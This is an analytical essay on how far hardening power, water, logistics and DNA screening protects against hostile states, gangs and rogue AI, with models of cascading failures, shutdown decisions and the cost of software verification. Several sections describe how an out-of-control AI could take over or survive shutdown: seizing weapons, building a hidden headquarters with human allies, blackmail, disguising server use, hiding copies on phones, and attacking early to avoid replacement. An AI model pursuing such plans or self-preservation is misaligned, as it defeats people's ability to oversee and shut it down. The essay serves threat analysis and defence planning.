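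Research on ordinary crime supports the same conclusion. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. It found displacement in 26% of observations, while in 27% crime also fell outside the protected area. Where crime did move to nearby places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area. Hostile states differ from ordinary criminals, but the review is good evidence against assuming that every attack prevented in one place will happen in another.

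Whether attacks on infrastructure move to unprotected targets depends largely on what limits the attackers. Suppose 100 towns have pump controllers exposed to the internet and a group has time to attack 30. If 50 towns fix theirs, the group can still attack 30 of the others, so the number of attacks doesn't fall. But if the group has a script that attacks every exposed controller it finds, fixing 50 prevents 50 attacks. AI lets attackers do more in the same time, so it may well lead to more attacks but less displacement from protected targets to unprotected ones.

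### Failures that spread between systems

The example assumed that a safer grid makes communications safer, but dependence between systems can also make protection less effective. If the new grid controllers need constant data from sensors across the country, an attack on communications could now disrupt the grid too. If that raised the expected harm from attacking communications from 35 to 55, the careful attacker would do more damage than before any system was protected.

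*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) showed how severe such dependence can be. It was motivated by Italy's 2003 blackout, in which failed power stations shut down parts of the communications network, which caused more power stations to fail. The paper modelled two networks in which a node fails if its partner in the other network fails or if it is cut off from the main connected part of its own network.

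For two large random networks, an attacker destroys some nodes in one of them and a share $p$ survives. If each node has $k$ links on average, the share $S$ of nodes still working after all the knock-on failures satisfies

$$S = p\,\left(1 - e^{-kS}\right)^2$$

For a single network, the same equation holds without the square. With four links per node, a single network's working core shrinks gradually and disappears once an attacker has destroyed 75% of the nodes. The paired networks collapse once the attacker has destroyed about 39%. Just before that point, about 31% of the nodes still work, and losing slightly more reduces this to zero.

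This is a reason to protect both networks, or the nodes in each that the other depends on, and to make the nodes less dependent. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) found that if enough nodes can work without a partner, the networks decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. A telephone exchange with a generator, for example, can work without the power grid until its fuel runs out.

Later work found that connections between systems can also limit failures. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2012), in *Suppressing Cascades of Load in Interdependent Networks*, modelled failures as overloads that spill from one node to its neighbours. Adding some links between two networks reduced the largest cascades, because each network could absorb some of the other's load, but too many links made large cascades worse.

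*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali et al., 2017) compared the simple model with more realistic ones of a power grid and its communications. In all but the most extreme case, stronger links between the grid and its communications made the system less vulnerable, because communications help control a failure as it spreads. Buldyrev and colleagues' model has no such control, so its 39% is a poor estimate for any real grid.

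A sensible design would use communications when available but not rely on them for safety. The water tank works like this if its gauge and pump are wired together. An attack on the telephone network might stop the AI from checking electricity prices, but the rule would still switch on the pump at 122 centimetres.

### Why there is no single offence–defence balance

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance* (2026), an essay from the blog The Course Correct, argues that there are many balances between attack and defence, because each depends on who is attacking whom and for what purpose. The essay is objecting to a more general form of the case for hardening, as supporters of defensive acceleration often talk as if the world had a single balance that technology could tip towards defence.

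It uses three invented countries. Countryland would have to spend three times as much to seize half of mountainous Nationplace as Nationplace would spend to stop it. To take the whole country, Countryland would have to spend only as much as Nationplace would spend to stop it, because Nationplace has too few people to defend all its territory. A slightly better defence of one half may therefore encourage Countryland to try to take the whole country.

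Verified software could have this problem too. If every water company installs the same firewall, disabling one town's pumps becomes much harder. But if somebody learns to break the signature scheme the firewall relies on, disabling every town's pumps may become easier than when each company had its own mediocre software. This is a serious drawback of the cheap copying that helps prevent displacement. Companies could reduce it by using two independently designed firewalls in series.

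In the essay's main example, defence in one place makes another more dangerous. Countryland builds walls along its borders with Nationplace and a third country, Stateground. Stateground has secretly stockpiled a highly infectious biological weapon, but has never used it for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls keep out Nationplace's army, but they would also keep the disease inside Countryland, so Stateground can now attack.

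A state with a computer worm that could wreck foreign utilities might hold back because the worm could spread to its own. Once the state has put verified firewalls around its waterworks, it has less reason to hold back. The danger is smaller if every country can have the same firewalls, which is a good reason to publish them.

The essay also considers rivals who could each attack first. It multiplies the two balances, with the attacker's cost over the defender's in each case:

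$$\frac{3}{1} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The 1/6 means that Nationplace could attack Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would need to defend itself. Because the result is below 1, the essay concludes that both countries have an incentive to attack, but the costs alone don't establish that. Dividing each country's cost of attack by its own cost of defence and multiplying the two ratios gives the same result, so a result below 1 guarantees only that attack is cheaper than defence for at least one of them. One such country may still be enough to start a war.

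The essay calls some defensive acceleration "very promising", especially in biotechnology, if people carry it out carefully, on a sufficient scale and with attention to the institutions around it. It argues, though, that people concerned about catastrophic risks put too much effort into defensive technology and too little into alliances and political institutions that can investigate and stop threats. That seems a fair warning about national strategy, but it is a weaker reason to forgo basic protections such as a password on a pump. The example of the walls shows only that a defence can backfire, not how often civilian protection does.

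### Gangs, states and out-of-control AI

Criminal gangs usually want money, which they can get from many targets besides vital systems. If the grid becomes too difficult to attack, a gang may attack a chain of furniture shops instead. Even if every gang that gave up on the grid did this, society would be far safer, though the shops would suffer. The exception is a gang that looks for victims who can't stop working, because it might move from the power company to a hospital. To defend against gangs, defenders should protect the vital organisations most likely to pay, rather than assume that the next target will be the most harmful one.

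A state at war fits the attacker–defender model better. It can study a country's systems for years and choose the attack that does the most damage or most helps its army. If better cybersecurity blocks a cyberattack, it can use missiles instead. In peacetime, though, fear of retaliation may deter it from attacking the targets where it would do the most harm. Some state-linked hackers also don't choose their targets carefully. The Iranian-affiliated group that attacked US plants in 2026 got in through badly configured controllers on the open internet, so securing those controllers would probably have prevented many of its attacks, even if the group then looked for others.

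The Course Correct doubts that defensive technology will do much to prevent great powers from using AI or biotechnology against each other. It also points out that the roles of attacker and defender aren't always fixed. Society is always the defender against a lone terrorist with a pathogen, but it might be tempted to strike first against a rival state, a well-funded terrorist group or a misaligned AI, and defensive technology doesn't make a first strike easier.

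How an out-of-control AI would choose its targets depends on what it wants and how capable it is. An AI that attacks early because its developers are about to replace it may have to attack whatever it can reach. Protecting three of the four systems would then help a great deal. A more patient AI could compare all four and choose communications, or wait until it can attack everything at once. It might also leave the grid alone because it needs the electricity.

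The careful attacker in Brown and colleagues' model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a capable AI, but perhaps not a pessimistic enough one, because it knows everything about the listed targets but can't add new ones. The Existential Risk Observatory's worry that a single undefended domain could be enough for a takeover applies equally to a domain nobody has listed. An AI that found such a domain might do more harm than the 35 in the example, which is only the harm from the worst target the defenders have thought of.

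## Which routes to catastrophe pass through protected systems

A gang that wants to black out a city needs the power grid to fail, whereas a rogue AI running on a rented server needs it to keep working. A proof that the grid will stay on helps against the gang but, if anything, slightly helps the AI. The benefit of protecting power, water, logistics and DNA synthesis therefore depends on what an attacker needs from them.

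### Six routes in published accounts

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that the spread of capable AI "hackers and virologists" would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Hardening helps most against the hackers, because it blocks the attacks that a proof covers and slows down anyone who then has to bribe an engineer or visit the plant. *Infinite Potential*, from the research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants had to respond to a cyberattack that might have come from a rogue AI. Many of them thought that if it had, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the attack had already spread so far. This favours putting protection in place before an attack.

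The virologists have to get past only one of the four systems, DNA screening. It can block someone who orders a known pathogen's DNA from a company that screens carefully, and it slows down someone who has to find a company that doesn't. But Consensus-1, the AI in *AI 2027*, could make the DNA itself by the time it attacks.

An AI might also seize weapons that already exist. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes a study that considered what would happen if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. The study concluded that this would be cataclysmic but would probably leave some people alive. Verifying a waterworks would not prevent such a launch. Verified components in the launch systems might, but militaries would have to install them.

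*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, describes two more routes. It considers AIs that are no smarter than people, and estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If these copies turned against humanity, they would seek an "AI headquarters", a place safe from shutdown where they could run servers and build military equipment. They could recruit human allies with money or promises, blackmail a political leader, or make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work while using them for something else.

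If an ally buys the land and rents the servers, the headquarters is an ordinary customer of the power company and breaks no rule that a grid controller could enforce. Freight companies and manufacturers could slow it down by checking who is buying large numbers of robots, but a proof would show only that they made the check, not that the buyer was honest.

The last route is what *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls "slow capture", and it involves no attack. Over several years, organisations come to depend on AI, their staff lose the skills to manage without it, and oversight weakens until people no longer have meaningful control. Running utilities with verified AI could even contribute to this.

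| Route | Described by | Effect of hardening the four systems |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on infrastructure | Hendrycks and colleagues, RAND | Blocks the attacks that the proofs cover and slows others |
| Engineered disease | Hendrycks and colleagues, Scientific American | DNA screening blocks some orders for known threats and slows other attempts; the rest leaves it untouched |
| Seizure of weapons | Scientific American, Cold Takes | Untouched |
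| Persuasion and capture of institutions | Cold Takes | Untouched |
| A hidden AI industry | Cold Takes | Slowed a little if sellers check their customers, otherwise untouched |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Gruetzemacher | Untouched, or slightly worse |

Hardening makes a large difference to only two of the six routes. Those two don't necessarily account for a third of the danger, because someone else might divide the routes differently and because the routes aren't equally likely. For example, a criminal gang can already hack a waterworks, but nobody has yet built a secret robot factory for an AI.

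### What AI adds to the biology route

Byrnes doubted that resilience could solve the problem of out-of-control AI, and engineered disease is one of the main reasons to share that doubt. How soon engineered disease becomes a serious threat depends partly on how much AI helps untrained people.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had to teach themselves a series of tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

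| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group did get further, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

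So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but fairly good evidence that those models didn't give beginners the skills of a virologist. The researchers also supplied the laboratory, the materials and the DNA, so the trial can't show whether AI helps people get past DNA-order screening, the one step that protection would make harder.

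The models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty.

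The company judged that Mythos 5.2, released in November, also stayed below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, notes that the decision depended heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. That reliance is a problem when new models appear every couple of months.

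DNA screening works best against known threats. It is therefore well suited to the CB-1 danger that AI developers report now, but it would work poorly against the new designs that a CB-2 model would help with.

The developers' own safeguards provide some protection here. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. These measures help only while the company controls the model, because a thief could run it without the safeguards.

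### When any route is enough, and when every step is needed

Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of success at each of four things, and defenders reduce three of those chances to 3%. If the four are separate routes and any one of them is enough, the chance of a catastrophe is

$$P_{\text{any}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{4} (1 - q_i)$$

where $q_i$ is the chance of success on route $i$. This falls from $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, to $1 - 0.7 \times 0.97^3$, or 36%. If they are instead four steps in one plan, and the attacker needs all of them, the chance is

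$$P_{\text{all}} = \prod_{i=1}^{4} q_i$$

which falls from $0.3^4$, or 0.8%, to $0.3 \times 0.03^3$, or 0.0008%. The same protection roughly halves the danger in one case and divides it by a thousand in the other.

When the routes are separate, the unprotected one soon matters more than the others combined. Perfect protection on the other three would reduce the chance that at least one route succeeds from 36% to only 30%, while halving the chance of success on the unprotected route would reduce it to 22%.

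Both formulas assume that success at one thing says nothing about success at another. That is doubtful for an AI, because a model that is good enough to break into a laboratory may well be good enough to deceive the staff. At the opposite extreme, success depends entirely on how capable the AI is, so an AI that can do something difficult can also do everything easier:

| | Before | After protecting three |
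|---|---|---|
| Any route is enough, chances independent | 76% | 36% |
| Any route is enough, capability decides everything | 30% | 30% |
| Every step is needed, chances independent | 0.8% | 0.0008% |
| Every step is needed, capability decides everything | 30% | 3% |

If capability decides everything and any one route is enough, protecting three of the four routes achieves nothing, because every AI that could have used those three can use the fourth. If every step is needed instead, the protection still helps, but it reduces the danger tenfold rather than a thousandfold.

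### Which structure the scenarios have

In Vermeer's Scientific American account, an AI would seemingly have to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to carry on without people once society collapsed. The RAND team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail.

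Hardening affects only the step of gaining physical control, though, and that step can itself be completed in several ways. The team thought that a combination of pathogens might be enough, and so might a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases. Suppose there are four such ways, each with a 30% chance, and the other three steps also have a 30% chance each. Then

$$P = 0.3^3 \times \left[1 - \prod_{i=1}^{4}(1-q_i)\right]$$

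and protecting three of the four ways reduces the chance from about 2.1% to about 1.0%. The danger was smaller to begin with because the attacker needs so much, but the protection still only halves it.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a takeover requires much less than extinction does. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of nine million. An AI that gained control this way could kill everyone later, or never. The objection seems right, and it makes Vermeer's list much less reassuring, because an AI in charge of a surrendered country would have people to run the power stations. But the German army had also invaded the Netherlands, so the bombing alone is a poor guide to how little force a takeover would need.

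The plan in Cold Takes also combines the two structures. The AIs need a headquarters, then enough resources, then a way to win, and the essay describes several options for each stage. Even the Observatory's example of a takeover with a single weapon is a series of steps, starting with the AI's escape. Blocking any one of them would stop that plan. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

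The biology trial gives a rare measurement of how hard it is to complete a whole series of tasks. More than two-thirds of the AI group completed the cell-culture task, but only one person in nineteen completed all three core tasks.

In most published scenarios, an attacker has several possible routes, each with several steps. A defence helps most at a step that many routes share. Nearly every plan needs people to help with it or ignore it, and every AI needs computers and electricity, but not many routes involve water supplies.

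### RAND's case for safeguards against a superintelligence

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise their 2025 RAND paper. They hypothesise that practical safeguards could work even against a superintelligence, because it would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Engineers already build security on such limits, and state exactly what they assume an attacker can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to detect, and don't expect perfect protection.

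Their example has two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. If AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, they take the keys offline. As AIvan becomes more capable, they add shielding against stray signals and then post-quantum cryptography. Finally, when they assume that it can invent new physics, they use a *one-time pad*, a random key as long as the message that they never use again. If $m$ is the message, $k$ the key and $\oplus$ means adding the bits one by one without carrying, Alice sends

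$$c = m \oplus k.$$

For every possible message $m'$ of the same length, exactly one key, $c \oplus m'$, would have produced $c$. All keys are equally likely, so $c$ reveals nothing except the length of the message, however clever AIvan is. This is a much stronger guarantee than ordinary cryptography offers, because ordinary cryptography relies on certain calculations being too hard. AI found new flaws in ordinary cryptography in December 2026.

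A one-time pad would keep messages on the water tank's remote link secret, but it wouldn't stop an intruder from changing them. An intruder who knows that the message is "pump on" could flip the right bits to turn it into an order to stop the pump, without learning the key. At a waterworks, tampering matters more than secrecy. One-time codes can detect tampering and, like the pad, they hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

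The keys for one 64-byte message a minute come to about 34 megabytes of pad a year, which fits easily on a memory stick. But somebody has to carry the stick to the pump, and the AI can try to persuade or deceive that person.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect this. They argue that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may expose the AI, so they suggest requiring several people to approve anything dangerous. If an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each of three people, and their decisions are independent, it has a 0.8% chance of persuading all three. But if one forged order from the director could convince all three, the chance may be close to 20% again.

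The Observatory likes this part of the paper best, but isn't sure that the chance of success can be made tiny. It points to Yudkowsky's old "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. He often succeeded, although some gatekeepers held out.

The Observatory is much harsher about the technical safeguards, many of which people have already defeated. The Stuxnet worm reached machines that were cut off from the internet. Shielding and cryptography fail if somebody opens the door or hands over the key, and an AI might need very little bandwidth to do harm. The Observatory also complains that the repeated expert reviews RAND wants could take years, and that such safeguards wouldn't stop an AI that invented a new kind of weapon.

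Stuxnet counts more against how people ran a plant than against a safeguard based on information theory, since it doesn't make a one-time pad any easier to break. The objection about scale is more serious. RAND's example protects one message between two people who know they have an enemy, and the Observatory doubts that anyone can protect everything an AI might use with a chain of careful people. Protecting the few hundred most dangerous targets this way would still be worthwhile, but an attacker could still go after the rest.

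### Living through an emergency shutdown

More resilient infrastructure could also help against a rogue AI without blocking any attack. If the AI depends on computers and electricity, people can try to switch them off, but a modern society depends on them too. Gruetzemacher argues that a more resilient society could survive such a shutdown, so its leaders would be more willing to order one.

Gruetzemacher lists five things that an advanced AI needs to operate on a global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. The response to a rogue AI would start with those whose loss would harm people least. At the lowest level, a company might isolate a single data centre. At the next level, governments would shut down groups of data centres or parts of the internet. Cutting off power and production would come last, because it would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for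 billions of people.

A simple calculation shows how resilience could affect the decision. Let $p$ be the probability that the AI will cause a catastrophe if nobody stops it, $H$ the harm it would do, $s$ the chance that a shutdown prevents this, and $C$ the harm done by the shutdown itself. Shutting down does less expected harm than waiting if

$$p > \frac{C}{sH}.$$

Suppose $H$ is 100, $C$ is 40 and the shutdown has an even chance of working. Leaders should act only if they are more than 80% sure the AI is about to cause a catastrophe, and they may never be that sure before it is too late. If stores of food and medicine and local sources of power reduce $C$ to 10, leaders should act if they are more than 20% sure. Under Gruetzemacher's similar rule, the threshold for each measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure would do.

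Being able to switch off an AI also helps against several of the routes that hardening doesn't address. An AI can't use blackmail or drones once it has no computers to run on. But switching it off won't stop a virus it has already released, and may not reach a hidden headquarters with its own generators. It also does little about slow capture, in which people can't bring themselves to switch the systems off or no longer know how to live without them.

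A shutdown might not work. In a 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer examined shutting down the global internet, damaging electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue one. None looked likely to be reliable, and all could be very disruptive. Gruetzemacher replies that disrupting a network can help even if part of it survives, but concedes that copies of the AI would probably persist around the world.

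A rogue AI might also prepare for the shutdown. Gruetzemacher describes one that hides pieces of itself on people's phones and computers, along with a program that reads the news and reassembles the AI once restrictions are lifted. Authorities would have to find those pieces before restoring service. The shutdown could therefore continue long after the AI was stopped, and food would run short.

The town's water tank is not ready for this, because its proof assumes that the pump has electricity. If the power goes off when the tank is full, at 200 centimetres, the town can draw the water down to the fire brigade's 100 centimetres in 50 minutes. The proof, the floats and the verified remote link can't refill the tank, but a diesel generator could power the pump. So Gruetzemacher's argument supports resilience in general much more than it supports guaranteed-safe AI.

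Verified AI could still contribute through small local grids that can run by themselves. Proofs work best on small networks, and a town whose grid could disconnect and keep running would be much better off in a national shutdown. But if the AI that balances the local grid runs in a distant data centre, it will shut down with everything else. The backup controller has to be on site and able to run the grid for weeks rather than minutes.

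Hardening a grid can also conflict with the ability to shut it down. If nobody can switch the grid off, a gang can't, but neither can people trying to stop an AI that runs on its power. Gruetzemacher wants all large power systems to keep a physical off switch that people control and that nobody can bypass by hacking alone, with two people needed to restart the system. The grid's safety specification would have to allow such shutdowns. If it required that the power never fail, an authorised shutdown would count as an attack, and a controller that followed the specification perfectly would resist it.

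A state that wanted a blackout could also try to trick leaders into using the off switch. Greater resilience would make that mistake less harmful but more likely, because leaders would be willing to act on weaker evidence.

Gruetzemacher hopes that a credible threat of shutdown would deter an AI from attempting a takeover. The threat might deter a patient AI, which could wait for better odds. But Gruetzemacher acknowledges that an AI whose developers will soon replace it might take large risks.

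## Whether protection can arrive in time, and what it does to limits on AI

A verified firewall protects a waterworks only after somebody has written it, proved it correct and installed it. AI has made the proof much less work, but an engineer still has to go to the pump to install the firewall. The time this takes also bears on the political question of whether protecting society gives people more time to limit dangerous AI or makes them less willing to limit it.

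### What a proof used to cost

The usual yardstick for the effort of verification is seL4, the kernel that held up well in the HACMS tests. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code, of which its developers had verified 7,500. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including the design and many new tools. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, attributes 20 person-years to the proof, with 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. The compiler CompCert had a lower ratio, but still needed more than five lines of proof per line of compiler code, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026).

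At half a day per line, proving a control program of 100,000 lines correct would take more than 200 person-years. Kleppmann says so few companies do this because, for most software, the bugs cost less than the proof would.

### How much AI has cut it

The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like kernel from MIT. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how they verified xv6's 6,657 lines with AI agents in 102 days, starting from a bare idea. If both worked on it every day, that is about 15 minutes of human effort per line, compared with about four hours for seL4. They also found 11 bugs. xv6 was not designed with verification in mind, which is encouraging for verifying existing control software.

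The two proofs cover different things, though. The xv6 proof goes further down, to the compiled bytes and a detailed model of the processor, and includes sudden power failures. But it doesn't show that the kernel stops one program from learning another's secrets, which seL4's developers have proved for theirs, or that the kernel will keep making progress. A kernel that froze permanently would still satisfy the theorem, and at the storage tank it would leave the monitor unable to shut the valve.

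Other estimates of the saving vary widely. Lean (2026) reports that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for Move, a language for financial contracts, in 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months. That is a four- or fivefold saving, with models from early in the year. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a task that needed about two person-days of manual proof and, by the company's own estimate, would have taken people almost three years. But the task was to translate statements from a textbook, and the two days exclude the work of building the system that did the rest.

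Several larger results followed in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about 123 widely used open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports that one researcher had AI agents write a small engine for running JavaScript, the language of web pages. A second group of agents then proved it memory-safe on one type of processor in four weeks.

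| Software | Length of proof | What the proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 kernel | 1.6 million lines | Everything the system may print for a set of typed commands, and the kernel's own integrity | Continued progress, secrecy between programs |
| 123 open-source libraries | 180 million lines | No crashes or memory errors from 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes | Whether the output is right |
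| Signal | 6.5 million lines | Security of one-to-one sessions and messages in a test program | The rest of the library |

The limits in the last two rows come partly from two 2026 EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* and *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*.

Even with those limits, this is a large change from 2009. It makes premise 3 of the case for verified protection, that AI will make proofs easy to produce, the best supported of the four. But the share of software with proofs may not rise. Ammann points out that AI agents can now produce more in an hour than a team of programmers once produced in months, so unverified code may accumulate even faster than proofs.

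### Why mathematics is the easier case

AI's most impressive proofs are in pure mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely by itself, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in the process. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had launched a community effort to produce such a proof, which he expected to take years.

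It is tempting to conclude that an AI capable of this could verify a power grid by the weekend. But everyone already agreed on what the mathematicians wanted to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem is that

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all positive whole numbers } a, b, c \text{ and } n > 2.$$

Nobody had to interview Fermat's customers. The statement has been the same since about 1637, and it won't change when somebody replaces a valve.

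The Signal proof, by contrast, rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, all of which have to be right. At 100 lines an hour, a careful review would take 260 hours, or about six and a half working weeks. Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't have to read their 1.6 million lines of proof, because a program checks them. But they were heavily involved in designing the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

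Some properties of software can be defined nearly as precisely as a theorem. "Does not crash" means much the same for every program, which helps explain how Anthropic could cover 123 libraries at once. A firewall that must drop unsigned messages is only a little harder to specify. Specifying a controller that must balance a grid fairly, cheaply and safely is a different kind of problem, and AI's record in mathematics is very little help in predicting how soon anyone will solve it.

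The number of lines is also a poor measure of what AI has achieved. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and Trustworthy Systems notes that mathematicians think more highly of short proofs than long ones.

### Getting it into fifty thousand waterworks

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three barriers: the right tools may not exist, using them may cost too much, and people may not adopt the verified code. According to the essay, AI should help with many of these problems, but organisational inertia may last for some time.

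The United States has about 450 large water systems, 4,500 medium-sized ones and 45,000 that serve 3,300 people or fewer, according to the three experts writing in CyberScoop. Many of the small systems lack the money and staff for ordinary security. A bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff would set security standards for the sector and provide $600 million a year. Divided evenly, that is about $12,000 a year for each system, which might be enough to buy and install a firewall but not a new control system.

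If a person-year of expert work costs $150,000, even 25 person-years of proof by hand would cost $3.75 million, or $75 for each of 50,000 waterworks. The proof is therefore not the main expense for a firewall that every company can copy, even when it is done by hand. Cheaper proofs matter far more for software that has to fit one particular plant.

If an engineer needs three days to install and test the firewall on one system, 500 engineers working 220 days a year could equip every system in a little over 16 months. This estimate assumes that the engineers are already hired and can find every modem.

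Replacing the controllers themselves is slower. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives 10 to 15 years as the typical lifetime of a component, against 3 to 5 in office computing. If plants replace their equipment evenly over 15 years, and every new controller from today is a verified one, then after $t$ years the protected share is

$$\frac{t}{15},$$

or about 7% at the end of 2027 and a third at the end of 2031. And plenty of new controllers won't be verified ones.

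The US government also cannot simply order the work, because the EPA lacks clear legal authority to impose broad cybersecurity rules on water companies. The agency tried in 2023 by reinterpreting existing regulations, but withdrew after industry opposition and court challenges. In a pilot programme in Texas, private security companies look for weaknesses and deal with them at no cost to the utilities. The CyberScoop experts think such efforts are well intentioned but don't address the underlying causes.

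British public money has gone into an earlier stage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has supported work on the seL4 kernel by Proofcraft (2026). Proofcraft proved the kernel correct for the 64-bit ARM design, a very common type of processor, in April 2024. It finished one part of the security proof a year later and the rest in August 2026, so these last two steps took more than two years. A proof about how the system starts up is still under way. People already trusted this kernel before the work began, and a manufacturer that wants to use it still has to build a product around it.

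A regulator or customer must also be willing to accept the proof. Ammann writes that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them. Her programme at ARIA is working on this, but it ends in late 2027, and she expects the most consequential uses to come afterwards, from other people. That is a sensible ambition for a research programme, but nobody should count on ARIA to have protected a country's infrastructure by the time the programme ends.

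### Buying time before capabilities spread

These delays would matter less if dangerous abilities stayed with a few developers for a long time. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between the first AI with some dangerous ability and the point when almost anyone can have one. At first only a few rich developers can afford to build such a system, but the cost keeps falling. Toner wants society to use this time to prepare, since she doubts anyone can stop the ability from spreading.

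If a system costs $C_0$ to build at first, the cost falls by a factor of $r$ each year, and an attacker can spend $B$, the buffer lasts

$$t = \frac{\log(C_0/B)}{\log r} \text{ years.}$$

If the initial cost is $100 million, a gang can spend $100,000, and costs fall tenfold a year, defenders have three years. If costs fall only threefold a year, they have a little over six years. Three years would be plenty for the firewalls, but by then plants would have replaced only a fifth of their controllers.

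The formula also assumes that the attacker must build the system. An attacker who steals or downloads it gets it at once. Renting one can be almost as quick, since the defenders in Project Glasswing had a head start of only about two months.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* makes a similar case for adapting society. It argues that controls on the models can't be enough because advanced AI is getting cheaper to develop, safeguards fail or get removed, and many abilities are useful for both attack and defence. It divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. At the waterworks, this might mean prosecuting hackers, fitting the firewall and keeping lorries ready to deliver water. The essay treats these measures as an addition to controls on AI, just as countries build flood defences as well as cutting emissions.

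Its historical example is the car. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, because of seat belts and crumple zones but also speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. This is a good example of adaptation working, but it is slightly awkward for people who hope to do without restrictions, because speed limits are restrictions. The adaptation also took more than half a century of mass motoring, which is far longer than anyone's estimate of the buffer for AI.

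### Whether safety makes the first disaster worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that buying time can make the outcome worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse.

Their argument about AI has the same structure. Its premises are that a safety failure will happen sooner or later, that failures get worse as AI gets more powerful, and that safety measures delay the first one. Its conclusion is that safety measures make the first failure worse, so people shouldn't adopt them. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so attacks like those on American waterworks in July fall far short. They present the argument as a puzzle because it looks sound but its conclusion is very hard to accept,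 though they think the obvious replies don't refute it.

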